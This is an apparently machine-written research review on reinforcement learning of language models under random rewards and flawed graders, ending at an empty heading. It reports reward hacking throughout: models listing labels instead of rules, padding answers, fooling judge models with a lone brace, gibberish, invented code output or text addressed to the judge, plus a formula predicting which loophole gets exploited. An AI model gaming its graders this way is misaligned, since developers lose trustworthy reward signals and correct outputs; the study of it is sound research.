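Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping either by switching it off in the code or by changing the batch sizes so that each batch led to a single update, which leaves nothing to clip. The share of code and the accuracy both rose with clipping, but the researchers found no reliable improvement without it over 650 steps, though individual runs rose or fell by chance.

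Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward training with similar settings and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the correction is too small for the model to learn anything from it.

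The runs are stronger evidence than that calculation because they show improvement with no clipping at all. The calculation compares only the sizes of the two parts, not their directions. Under random rewards, the unclipped part points a different way each time and largely cancels out, while a small correction that always favors the same tokens can add up over hundreds of steps. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) also reports gains with clipping disabled, but its rewards depend on the format and length of the response, so they carry information that a random reward does not.

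Chen and colleagues agree that clipping makes a model's outputs less varied. They disagree that this explains the gains, and propose that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already strong. If c of the G responses in a group are correct, they put the expected loss of useful signal at

$$\frac{c\,(G-c)}{G}.$$

With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 0.94 when either 15 or only 1 is correct, so the formula alone doesn't favor strong models. When most responses are correct, however, less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong ones. The loss also equals the entire signal that accurate rewards would have provided, so on average random rewards neither encourage nor discourage correct responses, however strong the model is. This analysis can explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why their accuracy rises.

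### Memorized test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5 improves because its pretraining data included the test questions. Like Tu and colleagues, they gave models truncated questions, but they also checked whether the models could supply the missing words. Given the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of a MATH-500 question about perfect powers word for word and then solved it. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question, about divisors.

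Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions and gave the right answer for 53.6%. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the rest for 3.8% and gave the right answer for 2.4%. On questions released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5, neither model reproduced the rest of any question, and they answered 2% and 1% correctly, respectively. This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized MATH-500 questions, because mathematical ability doesn't help with guessing the exact wording of a missing clause.

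To test training on questions the model had not memorized, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations. They trained on 700 expressions and tested on 300 others. The answers have many decimals, so exact matches were too rare to learn from, and the accurate reward instead ranged from 0 to 1 depending on how close the answer was. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, while rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

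This comparison doesn't isolate memorization, because the training questions and the form of the reward also changed. Without an interpreter to run the code, writing Python may help less with long arithmetic than with competition problems. If so, the lack of a gain from random rewards would also fit the code explanation.

The two explanations also overlap. Wu and colleagues use clipping to explain why random rewards would bring out memorized answers, arguing that the clip rarely pushes down the tokens of these answers because their probabilities are high. Some of Qwen's answers to truncated questions contained Python. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in a familiar question change but stops writing code when the story around them is rewritten. Their coauthor Nathan Lambert suspects, in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards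 actually works with Qwen 2.5*, that the model trained on test questions with altered numbers. If so, the code habit and the memorization may both come from the same pretraining data.

Results on the AIME exams point in this direction. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 exam by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 points when the model was rewarded for correct answers. On the 2025 exam, which is too recent for the model to have memorized, rewards other than those for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

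### Random rewards without a change of model family

Qwen, Llama and OLMo differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which part of pretraining matters. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared two checkpoints of one model, OLMo-2-7B, on synthetic arithmetic problems. The first was from the end of general pretraining, and the second was from 5 billion tokens later, early in mid-training, a phase that uses more carefully selected and task-focused data.

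Both checkpoints were trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, with 16 runs for each pairing of checkpoint and response set. On responses from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. On responses from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. Because both checkpoints learned from identical data, the number of wrong responses rewarded by luck cannot explain the difference between them, and something in the weights must have made the later checkpoint more responsive to the training.

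The results behind these averages are very uneven. In the group that gained 4.5 points on average, one run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the other 15 gained an average of about 0.4 points. A single run with random rewards, whether it succeeds or fails, is therefore poor evidence about a base model.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, but never exceeded 23% when they removed it too. Recall of particular training questions can't explain the improvement, since random tokens had replaced them, but familiarity with the type of problem still could, because mid-training is meant to provide it.

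### What each explanation covers

The code habit explains why a prompt that forces Python helps Qwen2.5-Math and harms Llama, and why amplifying existing behavior would help only some models. It doesn't explain the gains that remain when responses containing code receive no reward. Clipping could explain why random updates would amplify a habit, but Chen and colleagues' runs without clipping suggest that clipping isn't necessary.

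Memorization explains the completed questions and the much smaller gains on newer tests, but not all of the gains on synthetic problems. Chen and colleagues also cite a Llama model distilled from R1, which rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 with random rewards before training became unstable. This is a weak counterexample because, as they note, both its base model and its teacher show signs of contamination on this test. More usefully, they found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain in the same way, even though it may also be contaminated. This suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce these gains.

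*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable graders, describes the dispute as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. In all the explanations, though, the improvement comes from the starting model, since a random reward carries no information about which answers are right.

### One recipe on ten base models

Every base model can learn something from an accurate reward, but what it learns depends on the model. For SimpleRL-Zoo, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B, Mistral-7B, Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and five general Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. All ten runs used GRPO with the same settings, questions from the same two collections, and a reward based only on whether the answer was correct.

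Besides giving four models simpler prompts, the team matched the difficulty of the questions to each model, because training failed when the questions were too hard. Some of the differences between models may come from these changes to the recipe.

Average response length grew in every model except Qwen2.5-Math-7B. To find out what the extra text contained, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the reasoning in answers to a set of olympiad problems:

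- **Mistral-Small-24B** rarely checked its work or backtracked before training. Afterwards, about half of its responses did so.
- **Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B** checked their work and worked through cases three to four times as often as before. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200.
- **Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B** already checked their work often. This changed little, and their responses lengthened slowly.
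- **Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B** mainly learned to divide problems into smaller goals, which became four to five times as common.
- **Mistral-7B** produced longer text without more checking. Many responses were a jumble of languages that ran into the length limit.

A researcher who trained only Qwen2.5-7B might conclude that reinforcement learning has little effect on checking, while one who trained only Mistral-Small-24B might conclude that it creates the behavior. Length normalization in the objective can also lengthen answers, but all ten runs used the same objective, so normalization alone can't explain these differences.

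The Mistral result also suggests that reinforcement learning can do more than make existing answers more frequent. Zeng and colleagues tested Mistral-Small-24B on two competition tests before and after training, counting a question as solved if any of up to 128 attempts was correct. The trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead. If training had only made the base model's correct answers more frequent, the gap should have closed as the number of attempts grew.

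### The spread across rewards and across base models

The table below compares five rewards on one base model with five base models under one reward. It includes only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so model size has little effect on the comparison. The upper half comes from Shao and colleagues and the lower half from Zeng and colleagues. All figures are for MATH-500, in percent or percentage points.

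| What varies | Base model | Reward | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Correct answer | 49.4 | 78.5 | 29.1 |
| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Majority vote | 49.4 | 76.5 | 27.1 |
| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Wrong answer | 49.4 | 73.5 | 24.1 |
| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Random | 49.4 | 70.8 | 21.4 |
| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Boxed answer | 49.4 | 63.2 | 13.8 |
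| Base model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Correct answer | 63.6 | 80.2 | 16.6 |
| Base model | Qwen2.5-7B | Correct answer | 64.6 | 78.2 | 13.6 |
| Base model | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Correct answer | 19.4 | 39.6 | 20.2 |
| Base model | Llama-3.1-8B | Correct answer | 13.6 | 23.0 | 9.4 |
| Base model | Mistral-7B | Correct answer | 4.2 | 15.8 | 11.6 |

Final scores on this test differ by 15 points across rewards and by 64 points across base models, so the base model largely determines the final score. Most of the difference between base models existed before training, when their scores already differed by 60 points. Gains from training vary by 15 points across rewards and 11 across base models, so the reward affects the gain at least as much as the base model does.

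The two halves use different questions and prompts, and Zeng and colleagues sampled the trained models at a higher temperature than the base models. The gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct answers, 29.1 and 16.6 points, differ mostly because the starting scores differ. This doesn't affect the differences in gain between rewards, because all five runs began from the same model and an error in its score shifts every gain equally.

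A random-reward run is a useful control for the same reason, and *Spurious Rewards* recommends including one. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding correct answers raised the score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. If a method raises this model's score by 20 points, little of that gain may come from its reward.

These experiments measured accuracy and style, not reward hacking. A random reward can't be exploited, because every response has the same chance of earning it. The results show that training can make an already common habit more common, so a model's tendency to use an exploit before training could plausibly predict reward hacking. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues tested that.

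## Training one model against different graders

A model can exploit a grader that makes the same mistake every time, but not random rewards. To measure the effect of such a grader, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained two copies of one model on logic puzzles about trains. They rewarded one copy for labeling the trains correctly and the other for rules that still worked after the trains had been renamed. The first copy increasingly listed the labels instead of finding the rule.

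### A list that passes as a rule

Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and states which trains go east and which go west. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the difference. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The model could also write that train0 goes east and train1 goes west, which only restates what the puzzle already said.

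The *extensional* checker applies the answer to the original trains and compares the labels, so both answers pass. The *isomorphic* checker first renames the trains to t1 and t2 and renames their cars, but keeps the colors. The red-car rule still picks out t1, but the list fails because there is no longer a train called train0.

Helff and colleagues started both runs from Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, the OLMo 3 checkpoint that the standard pipeline next trains with reinforcement learning. They trained each copy for about 500 steps, with a maximum reward of 10, and tracked both checkers' scores throughout. In the run that used the extensional checker, the two scores rose together for about 250 steps. After that, the extensional score kept rising while the isomorphic score leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. In the run that used the isomorphic checker, the gap stayed near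 zero.

A genuine rule earns the same score from both checkers, so the gap between their scores measures the reward for answers that depend on the names. If every answer earns either 10 or 0, about 35% of answers were passing because they depended on the names by the end.

GRPO can explain why the gap kept widening. It reinforces a passing list as strongly as a correct rule, and this reinforcement is strongest on a hard puzzle where the list is the only answer in the group that passes. Listing also works on every puzzle, so once an update makes it more common on one, it is likely to appear more often on the others and earn reward there too.

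This result rests on only one run with each checker. There is little need to rerun the isomorphic case to confirm its near-zero gap, since a list of names earns no reward there. The extensional run shows that a flawed checker can lead this model to list labels, but not how often that would happen or whether the change usually comes around step 250. The isomorphic checker is also flawed, because an answer that spelled out every feature of each eastbound train would still pass after the renaming, although it would be little better than a list.

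The evidence from released models is mixed. Helff and colleagues tested three models from the OLMo 3 family on 1,000 puzzles each. OLMo 3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning than OLMo 3 32B, produced 13 shortcuts, while OLMo 3 32B and OLMo 3 7B produced none. Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as systematic in models trained with RLVR and absent in others, but two of these three RLVR models produced none, so RLVR alone is not enough to cause them.

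### Leaky tests for code

The train puzzles have an obvious loophole, but most flaws in real graders are harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of training a model against a grader with one of these less obvious flaws. The grader was the set of tests that comes with MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python exercises. Each exercise has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them all. The alternative grader replaced these with about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise.

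Before collecting data, Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and the criteria for judging them. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises for 400 steps, with five seeds for each grader. Zhang then repeated the design with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Zhang measured the models' pass rate on 292 exercises not used in training, always grading with the generated tests.

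During training, the Qwen models graded with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the others. On the held-out exercises they scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. Zhang had decided in advance that a difference of up to 1.5 points would count as harmless. The other two model families also stayed within that limit overall, although the Llama results were too uncertain to rule out a larger drop on the MBPP exercises alone.

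Zhang counted a program as a false positive if it passed the original tests and failed the generated ones. The five Qwen runs produced 2,821 false positives. Zhang audited all of them and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Many of the others failed because of a faulty test, an invalid input, a disputed convention or a time limit. The confirmed share has a wide interval, from 36% to 61%, because a few exercises account for many of the false positives. It was 68.84% under the first version of the audit rules and fell as Zhang found more reasons to excuse a program. Of the other two families, one had a confirmed share of 45.37%, and Llama, whose programs were audited less thoroughly, had 62.78%.

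### Why the leak had so little measured effect

Fewer wrong programs earned rewards than the inflated reward suggests. False positives made up 8.8% of all the programs the Qwen models wrote in these runs and about 15% of the programs that earned a reward. (The paper once gives 8.82% as the share of rewarded programs, but its other totals fit only the share of all programs.) The audit confirmed that fewer than half of these false positives were wrong, so only about 7% of the rewards went to programs confirmed to be wrong.

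Most of those rewards also came from a minority of exercises. On the 77 training exercises Zhang had identified as leaky beforehand, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. When a group contained both a correct program and a false positive, both got the same advantage, so the reward did not favor the false positive. False positives received all the positive advantage in only 11.9% of the groups in which any program passed.

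A bug that passes the tests for one exercise is also of little use on another. Even within the exercise that Zhang identifies as the largest source of lasting false positives, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. The models had no single answer that earned a reward on every exercise, as the list of train names does on every puzzle. The share of false positives among rewarded programs barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Zhang also found many of the same wrong outputs in samples from the models before training, and concludes that the leaky tests selected errors the models already made rather than creating new ones.

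The small scale leaves much uncertain. Both sets of Qwen models gained only about two points on the held-out exercises. The 1.5-point limit is most of that gain, and even the upper bound on the loss, 0.75 points, is about a third of it. The leaky tests could therefore have noticeably reduced what the models learned.

Zhang also trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three seeds for each grader, and found no growth in the share of groups where only false positives passed. The DeepSeek result is fairly convincing, but a rise of four percentage points would probably not have shown up in the Llama runs. All of these models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs. A larger model working on longer tasks may find a way to pass tests that works across many tasks.

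### Random errors and consistent errors

The false positives in Zhang's study recur every time the model writes the same wrong program. Random errors change from one attempt to the next, and Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training can tolerate many of them. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with the original tests, but with probability p they reversed every test result for a whole group of responses. This changes each reward r to 1 − r and each advantage A to −A. The average advantage is then

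$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

Without clipping, the average update at p = 0.2 points in the right direction with 60% of its strength. At p = 0.5, the test results contribute nothing on average.

Without added errors, the trained models scored 0.890 on held-out exercises. The average score stayed within one percentage point of this at error rates up to 20%, and was two points lower at 30%. These averages come from three to six seeds per setting, and their intervals include larger losses, such as 2.9 points at 20%. Scores dropped much further at 40% and above.

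Errors drawn separately for each response or each test did more harm than errors that affected the whole group. At a rate of 10%, the best scores were 0.864 for per-response errors and 0.854 for per-test errors (two seeds each), compared with 0.891 for whole-group errors. Plesner and colleagues scored the trained models with the same kind of three-test suite that Zhang calls leaky, so their clean baseline may include some false positives.

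*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random grading errors with consistent ones by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and measuring their true accuracy throughout. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. A checker that rejected correct answers containing a common formatting marker had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid the marker.

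Consistent false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the models improved for a while and then stopped. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so the models had little left to learn from. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy also leveled off early, because models could open with that word and otherwise solve the problem as usual. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. The models wrote Python code, made up its output and gave that as the answer. For the sum above, one model answered −33.054 instead of 79.637.

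The two keyword checkers have the same kind of flaw, but one only limited learning while the other ruined it. Egashira and colleagues conclude that a checker's error rate before training doesn't predict the result. They also found a flaw that ruined training, although a version of it with more errors only limited learning. The version with more errors accepted wrong answers on both sides of the right one, while the harmful version accepted them unevenly.

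### Seven degraded checkers and an exact score

Studies of graders usually need a second, imperfect grader to measure how good the answers really are. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a task with an exact solution. The model explains why an access-control policy allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain, and the model must name the ones that determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check them all and find every minimal set of features that is enough to determine a decision.

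The exact score combines *precision*, the share of the named features that matter, with *recall*, the share of a minimal set that the model named. Suppose three features determine a decision and the model names eight, including those three. Its precision is 3/8, its recall is 1, and the combined score is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.375 \times 1}{0.375 + 1} \approx 0.55.$$

A checker that asks only whether the named features are sufficient to settle the decision would give this answer full marks.

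Arunkumar and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model until it scored 0.731 on policies it had not seen. They then ran 150 steps of training from that checkpoint with the exact checker and with each of seven degraded ones, using one or two seeds. The table gives the exact scores on 96 held-out requests, each with a standard error of about 0.02.

| Checker used in training | Flaw | Exact score afterwards |
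|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Stale policy | One rule is missing from its copy of the policy | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model judge | A language model identifies the named features | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | Treats related features as the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature with a probability of 5% | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | Misreads each feature with a probability of 15% | 0.678, 0.648 |
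| Noise, 30% | Misreads each feature with a probability of 30% | 0.641 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision but ignores the explanation | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Has no penalty for irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Accepts any set that settles the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

With the sufficiency checker, the model learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The recall-only checker also led to padding. With the sufficiency checker, the average number of features named rose from 6.0 to 7.5 with one seed and from 5.1 to 8.6 with the other, while with the exact checker it fell to just under four. On held-out requests, the sufficiency checker gave the first seed's model a score of 0.940, but its true score was 0.667.

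The outcome-only checker failed for a different reason. Almost every response stated the right decision, so the responses in a group usually got the same reward. This left the model nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps, and it ended close to where it started.

The stale-policy checker gave scores that were much too low, but it usually ranked the better explanation higher. Group-relative training depends mostly on that ranking, so the low scores did no measurable harm. The model judge also did no measurable harm, though that result comes from a single run with one judge.

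Arunkumar and colleagues stress the danger of "optimistic" checkers, which give higher scores than the answers deserve. They estimate that these checkers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones, with an interval from 1.7 to 7.3, after adjusting for how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations and how often it produced an update. By final score, however, heavy noise was just as harmful as the sufficiency checker.

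The 15% noise here also isn't comparable to a 15% error rate in the study by Plesner and colleagues, because it applies to each of ten features. The chance of misreading at least one feature is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, so most explanations got a distorted score.

The padding effect recurred in later runs, but it was smaller. In the original runs, training with the sufficiency checker lowered the true score by 0.218 compared with the exact checker. Arunkumar and colleagues then rewrote the training software and varied the model, numerical precision and other settings. The sufficiency checker lowered the true score in all ten further runs, but only by 0.017 to 0.096. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller effect, and none accounted for it.

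### Rules and model judges in mathematics

Arunkumar and colleagues designed their flaws deliberately, but the flaws in mathematics checkers are unintended. The common rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, tested three of them on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers also rejected about 14% of correct answers. For example, a rule might not match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". A language model can often identify such equivalents, so Huang and colleagues tried adding one as a judge.

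Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR's problems with four graders. One used only Hugging Face's Math-Verify rules. The other three applied the same rules first, then sent every answer the rules rejected to a judge model with 1.5 billion parameters. The judges were R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a version of it that they had fine-tuned for checking answers, and general-verifier, a specialized judge from another group. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics tests, in percent, for the best checkpoint of a single run with each grader.

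| Grader in training | Tests scored by rules | Tests scored by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8 | 42.6 |
| Rules only | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| Rules and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.3 | 60.4 |
| Rules and the fine-tuned judge | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| Rules and general-verifier | 57.8 | 60.0 |

Adding the unmodified judge raised accuracy by 3.2 points when rules scored the tests, but by 2.0 points when GPT-4o did. The rules evidently rejected some correct answers during testing as well as training, which made the model trained with rules alone look worse than it was. With one run per grader, even the 2.0-point gain could partly be due to chance.

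The table shows only the best checkpoints, so it leaves out what happened later with the fine-tuned judge. After about 450 iterations, the training reward suddenly rose far above GPT-4o's assessment of the model's answers, and accuracy on the tests then collapsed. The model had learned to respond with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, and the judge accepted both as correct.

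On ordinary answers that the rules rejected, fine-tuning raised this judge's recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. Huang and colleagues then tried to fool both versions with nonsense answers. The unmodified judge accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% and 10.6% for the fine-tuned judge. Although both judges were often fooled, only the training run with the fine-tuned judge collapsed. That difference may be due to chance, since a model can exploit a judge's weakness only if it happens to sample an output that fools it.

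These tests still revealed weaknesses that did not show up in measurements on ordinary answers. Two versions of another judge, xVerify, give a verdict without written reasoning. The nonsense answers in the same comparison fooled them at most 1.1% of the time.

Plesner and colleagues also found large differences between judges on MBPP. Instead of running each program's tests, they had a judge model predict whether the program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, not far below the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its best score was only 0.704. Each result comes from one seed, and the two judges differed in both the number and the kinds of mistakes they made.

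### Better judges with incomplete rubrics

An open-ended question may have no single correct answer to check, so developers can instead write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or unmet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They kept the rubrics and all other settings the same and ran one seed for each judge in each field.

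To check whether the judges gave credit correctly, three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics. The comparison covers criteria that the training judge marked as newly satisfied since the previous checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these criteria that all three stronger models rejected.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones. The judges made similar mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. The most common mistake was giving full credit to an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, for example by stating a drug's dose without the required warning.

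Even with the strong judge, training on medical questions made the model's answers better by the rubric but worse overall, according to the three reference models. They preferred the trained model's answers to the starting checkpoint's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the checkpoint's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

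The rubrics are a likely cause. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. The model could therefore earn more by adding claims, even if some were wrong. During training, the share of inclusion criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

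Mahmoud and colleagues changed the judge but not the balance of the rubric, so their experiment doesn't prove this explanation. Training with rubrics that put more weight on errors would test it. Overall quality fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one, by 0.95 points compared with 2.26 on medical questions and by 0.31 compared with 1.65 on scientific questions. The reference models may have biases of their own, though their marks on individual criteria agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

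### Which grader errors did damage

The experiments differ in what they changed and how often they repeated it:

| Study | Starting checkpoint | Graders compared | Runs per grader | Effect on the intended task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helff and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO | Labels checked with original or new names | 1 | Progress stopped while reward kept rising |
| Zhang | Three coding models, 1–1.5 billion parameters | Original or generated tests | 5 for each model | 0.20 points lower for Qwen |
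| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Tests with whole-group random errors | 3–6 | Within 1 point at error rates up to 20% |
| Egashira and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B | Random or consistent errors | At least 1 for each model | From a delay to near-zero accuracy |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model | Exact checker or one of seven degraded ones | 1–2 | From no measurable loss to a loss of about 0.23 |
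| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Rules alone or with a judge | 1 | A gain of 2–3 points with one judge, eventual collapse with another |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Weak or strong judge with the same rubrics | 1 in each field | Lower overall quality with both judges |

The worst damage came from false positives that rewarded the same trick on many different tasks. These tricks included a list of train names, a padded explanation, a single brace and a block of Python with invented output. The leaky MBPP tests also accepted wrong answers consistently, but a bug that passed on one exercise didn't help with the next. The small size of Zhang's models can't fully explain why these tests had a small effect, because consistent false positives clearly harmed a 1.7-billion-parameter model in the arithmetic experiments.

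Grading errors that rejected correct answers were usually less harmful. The model could avoid a forbidden format and could still learn from a stale policy that ranked most answers correctly. Random errors did little harm when they reversed the results for a whole group, but noise that distorted most individual scores was as harmful as a checker that rewarded padding. A rubric that gave too little weight to errors could also do damage, even if the judge made no mistakes.

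The study with the most seeds found one of the smallest effects. Several of the most severe failures come from single runs, which show that a flaw can ruin training but not how often it does. Repeating the extensional run on the train puzzles with five seeds, as Zhang did with MBPP, would show whether listing is the usual outcome.

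## Why a model learns one loophole and not another

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trick only if the model sometimes produces it and the grader sometimes accepts it. Huang and colleagues tried nonsense answers on their judges and measured how often the judges accepted them, but not how often a model would write such answers during training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied the two rates to predict, before training, which trick a model would exploit first.

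### Exposure

A trick's *propensity* is how often the starting checkpoint produces it, and its false-positive rate is how often the grader accepts it. With N responses per training step, its *exposure* is

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}.$$

This is the number of rewarded examples of the trick to expect in one step at the start of training.

Suppose each step has 256 responses and the judge has two weaknesses. In 2.0% of its responses, the model claims that an advanced algorithm has confirmed the answer, and the judge accepts 61% of these claims. In another 0.5%, the model asserts that certain theorems prove the answer, and the judge accepts 90%. The exposures are

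$$256 \times 0.020 \times 0.61 \approx 3.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 256 \times 0.005 \times 0.90 \approx 1.2.$$

The appeal to theorems fools the judge more reliably, but the appeal to an algorithm earns rewards almost three times as fast. If the model needed 400 rewarded examples to learn a trick, and these rates stayed constant, it would learn the algorithm appeal in about 130 steps and the theorem appeal in about 350.

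### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a judge model as the only source of reward. They tracked 14 kinds of empty answer, including a lone opening brace, the word "True", the phrase "Thought process:" and instructions addressed to the judge. They measured the judge's false-positive rate for each kind by submitting one example of it as the answer to 471 problems. They also measured the model's propensity to give each kind of answer before reinforcement learning, using 4,000 samples and treating hard and easy problems separately.

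The model naturally used the tricks far too rarely for this experiment, in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if a judge accepted every one, the combined exposure would be below 0.03. To make the tricks more common, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing about a quarter of them with the tricks. Each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three seeds so that every trick appeared at all three levels for every judge.

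The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Four judges were paired with hard problems and, separately, with easy ones, and three more judges with hard problems only, with three seeds for every pairing. The other three runs were controls with no tricks in the fine-tuning data. A trick counted as exploited once the share of test outputs that used it to fool the judge had risen by more than five percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

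In all 12 runs where the model exploited a trick, the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That first trick also had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs, and the highest propensity in two. The model never learned a trick with an exposure below 1.92 in any main run. It exploited no tricks in the controls or in the 12 runs on easy problems.

The 12 successful predictions came from runs that began from only three fine-tuned checkpoints, so they are not independent. Six further runs are a useful check because each had its own checkpoint. Each run used only two tricks, which made up 3.0% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, and the researchers chose each pair so that one trick had the higher propensity and the other the higher false-positive rate. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six. Two of these runs closely resembled the invented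 example. One trick had a propensity of about 2.1% and a false-positive rate of 0.61, while the other had a propensity of about 0.4–0.6% and a false-positive rate of 0.90. In both runs, the model exploited the more common trick first.

Exposure also predicted how quickly a trick took hold. Tricks with twice the exposure needed about half as many steps, taking hold after 234 to 804 rewards in the main runs. Exposure did not predict later switches between tricks. In three of the six runs with two tricks, the other trick later took over because the judge accepted it more often. In one of these runs, the model was exploiting the brace by step 40 and "Thought process:" by step 50.

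These results help explain why Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge led to a collapse while the original model did not. When Lyu and colleagues tested both judges, the fine-tuned one accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems and the original accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, the trained model exploited the fine-tuned judge with all three seeds but exploited the original with only one, the seed in which the top exposure exceeded 1.92.

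### Why hard problems make exploitation easier

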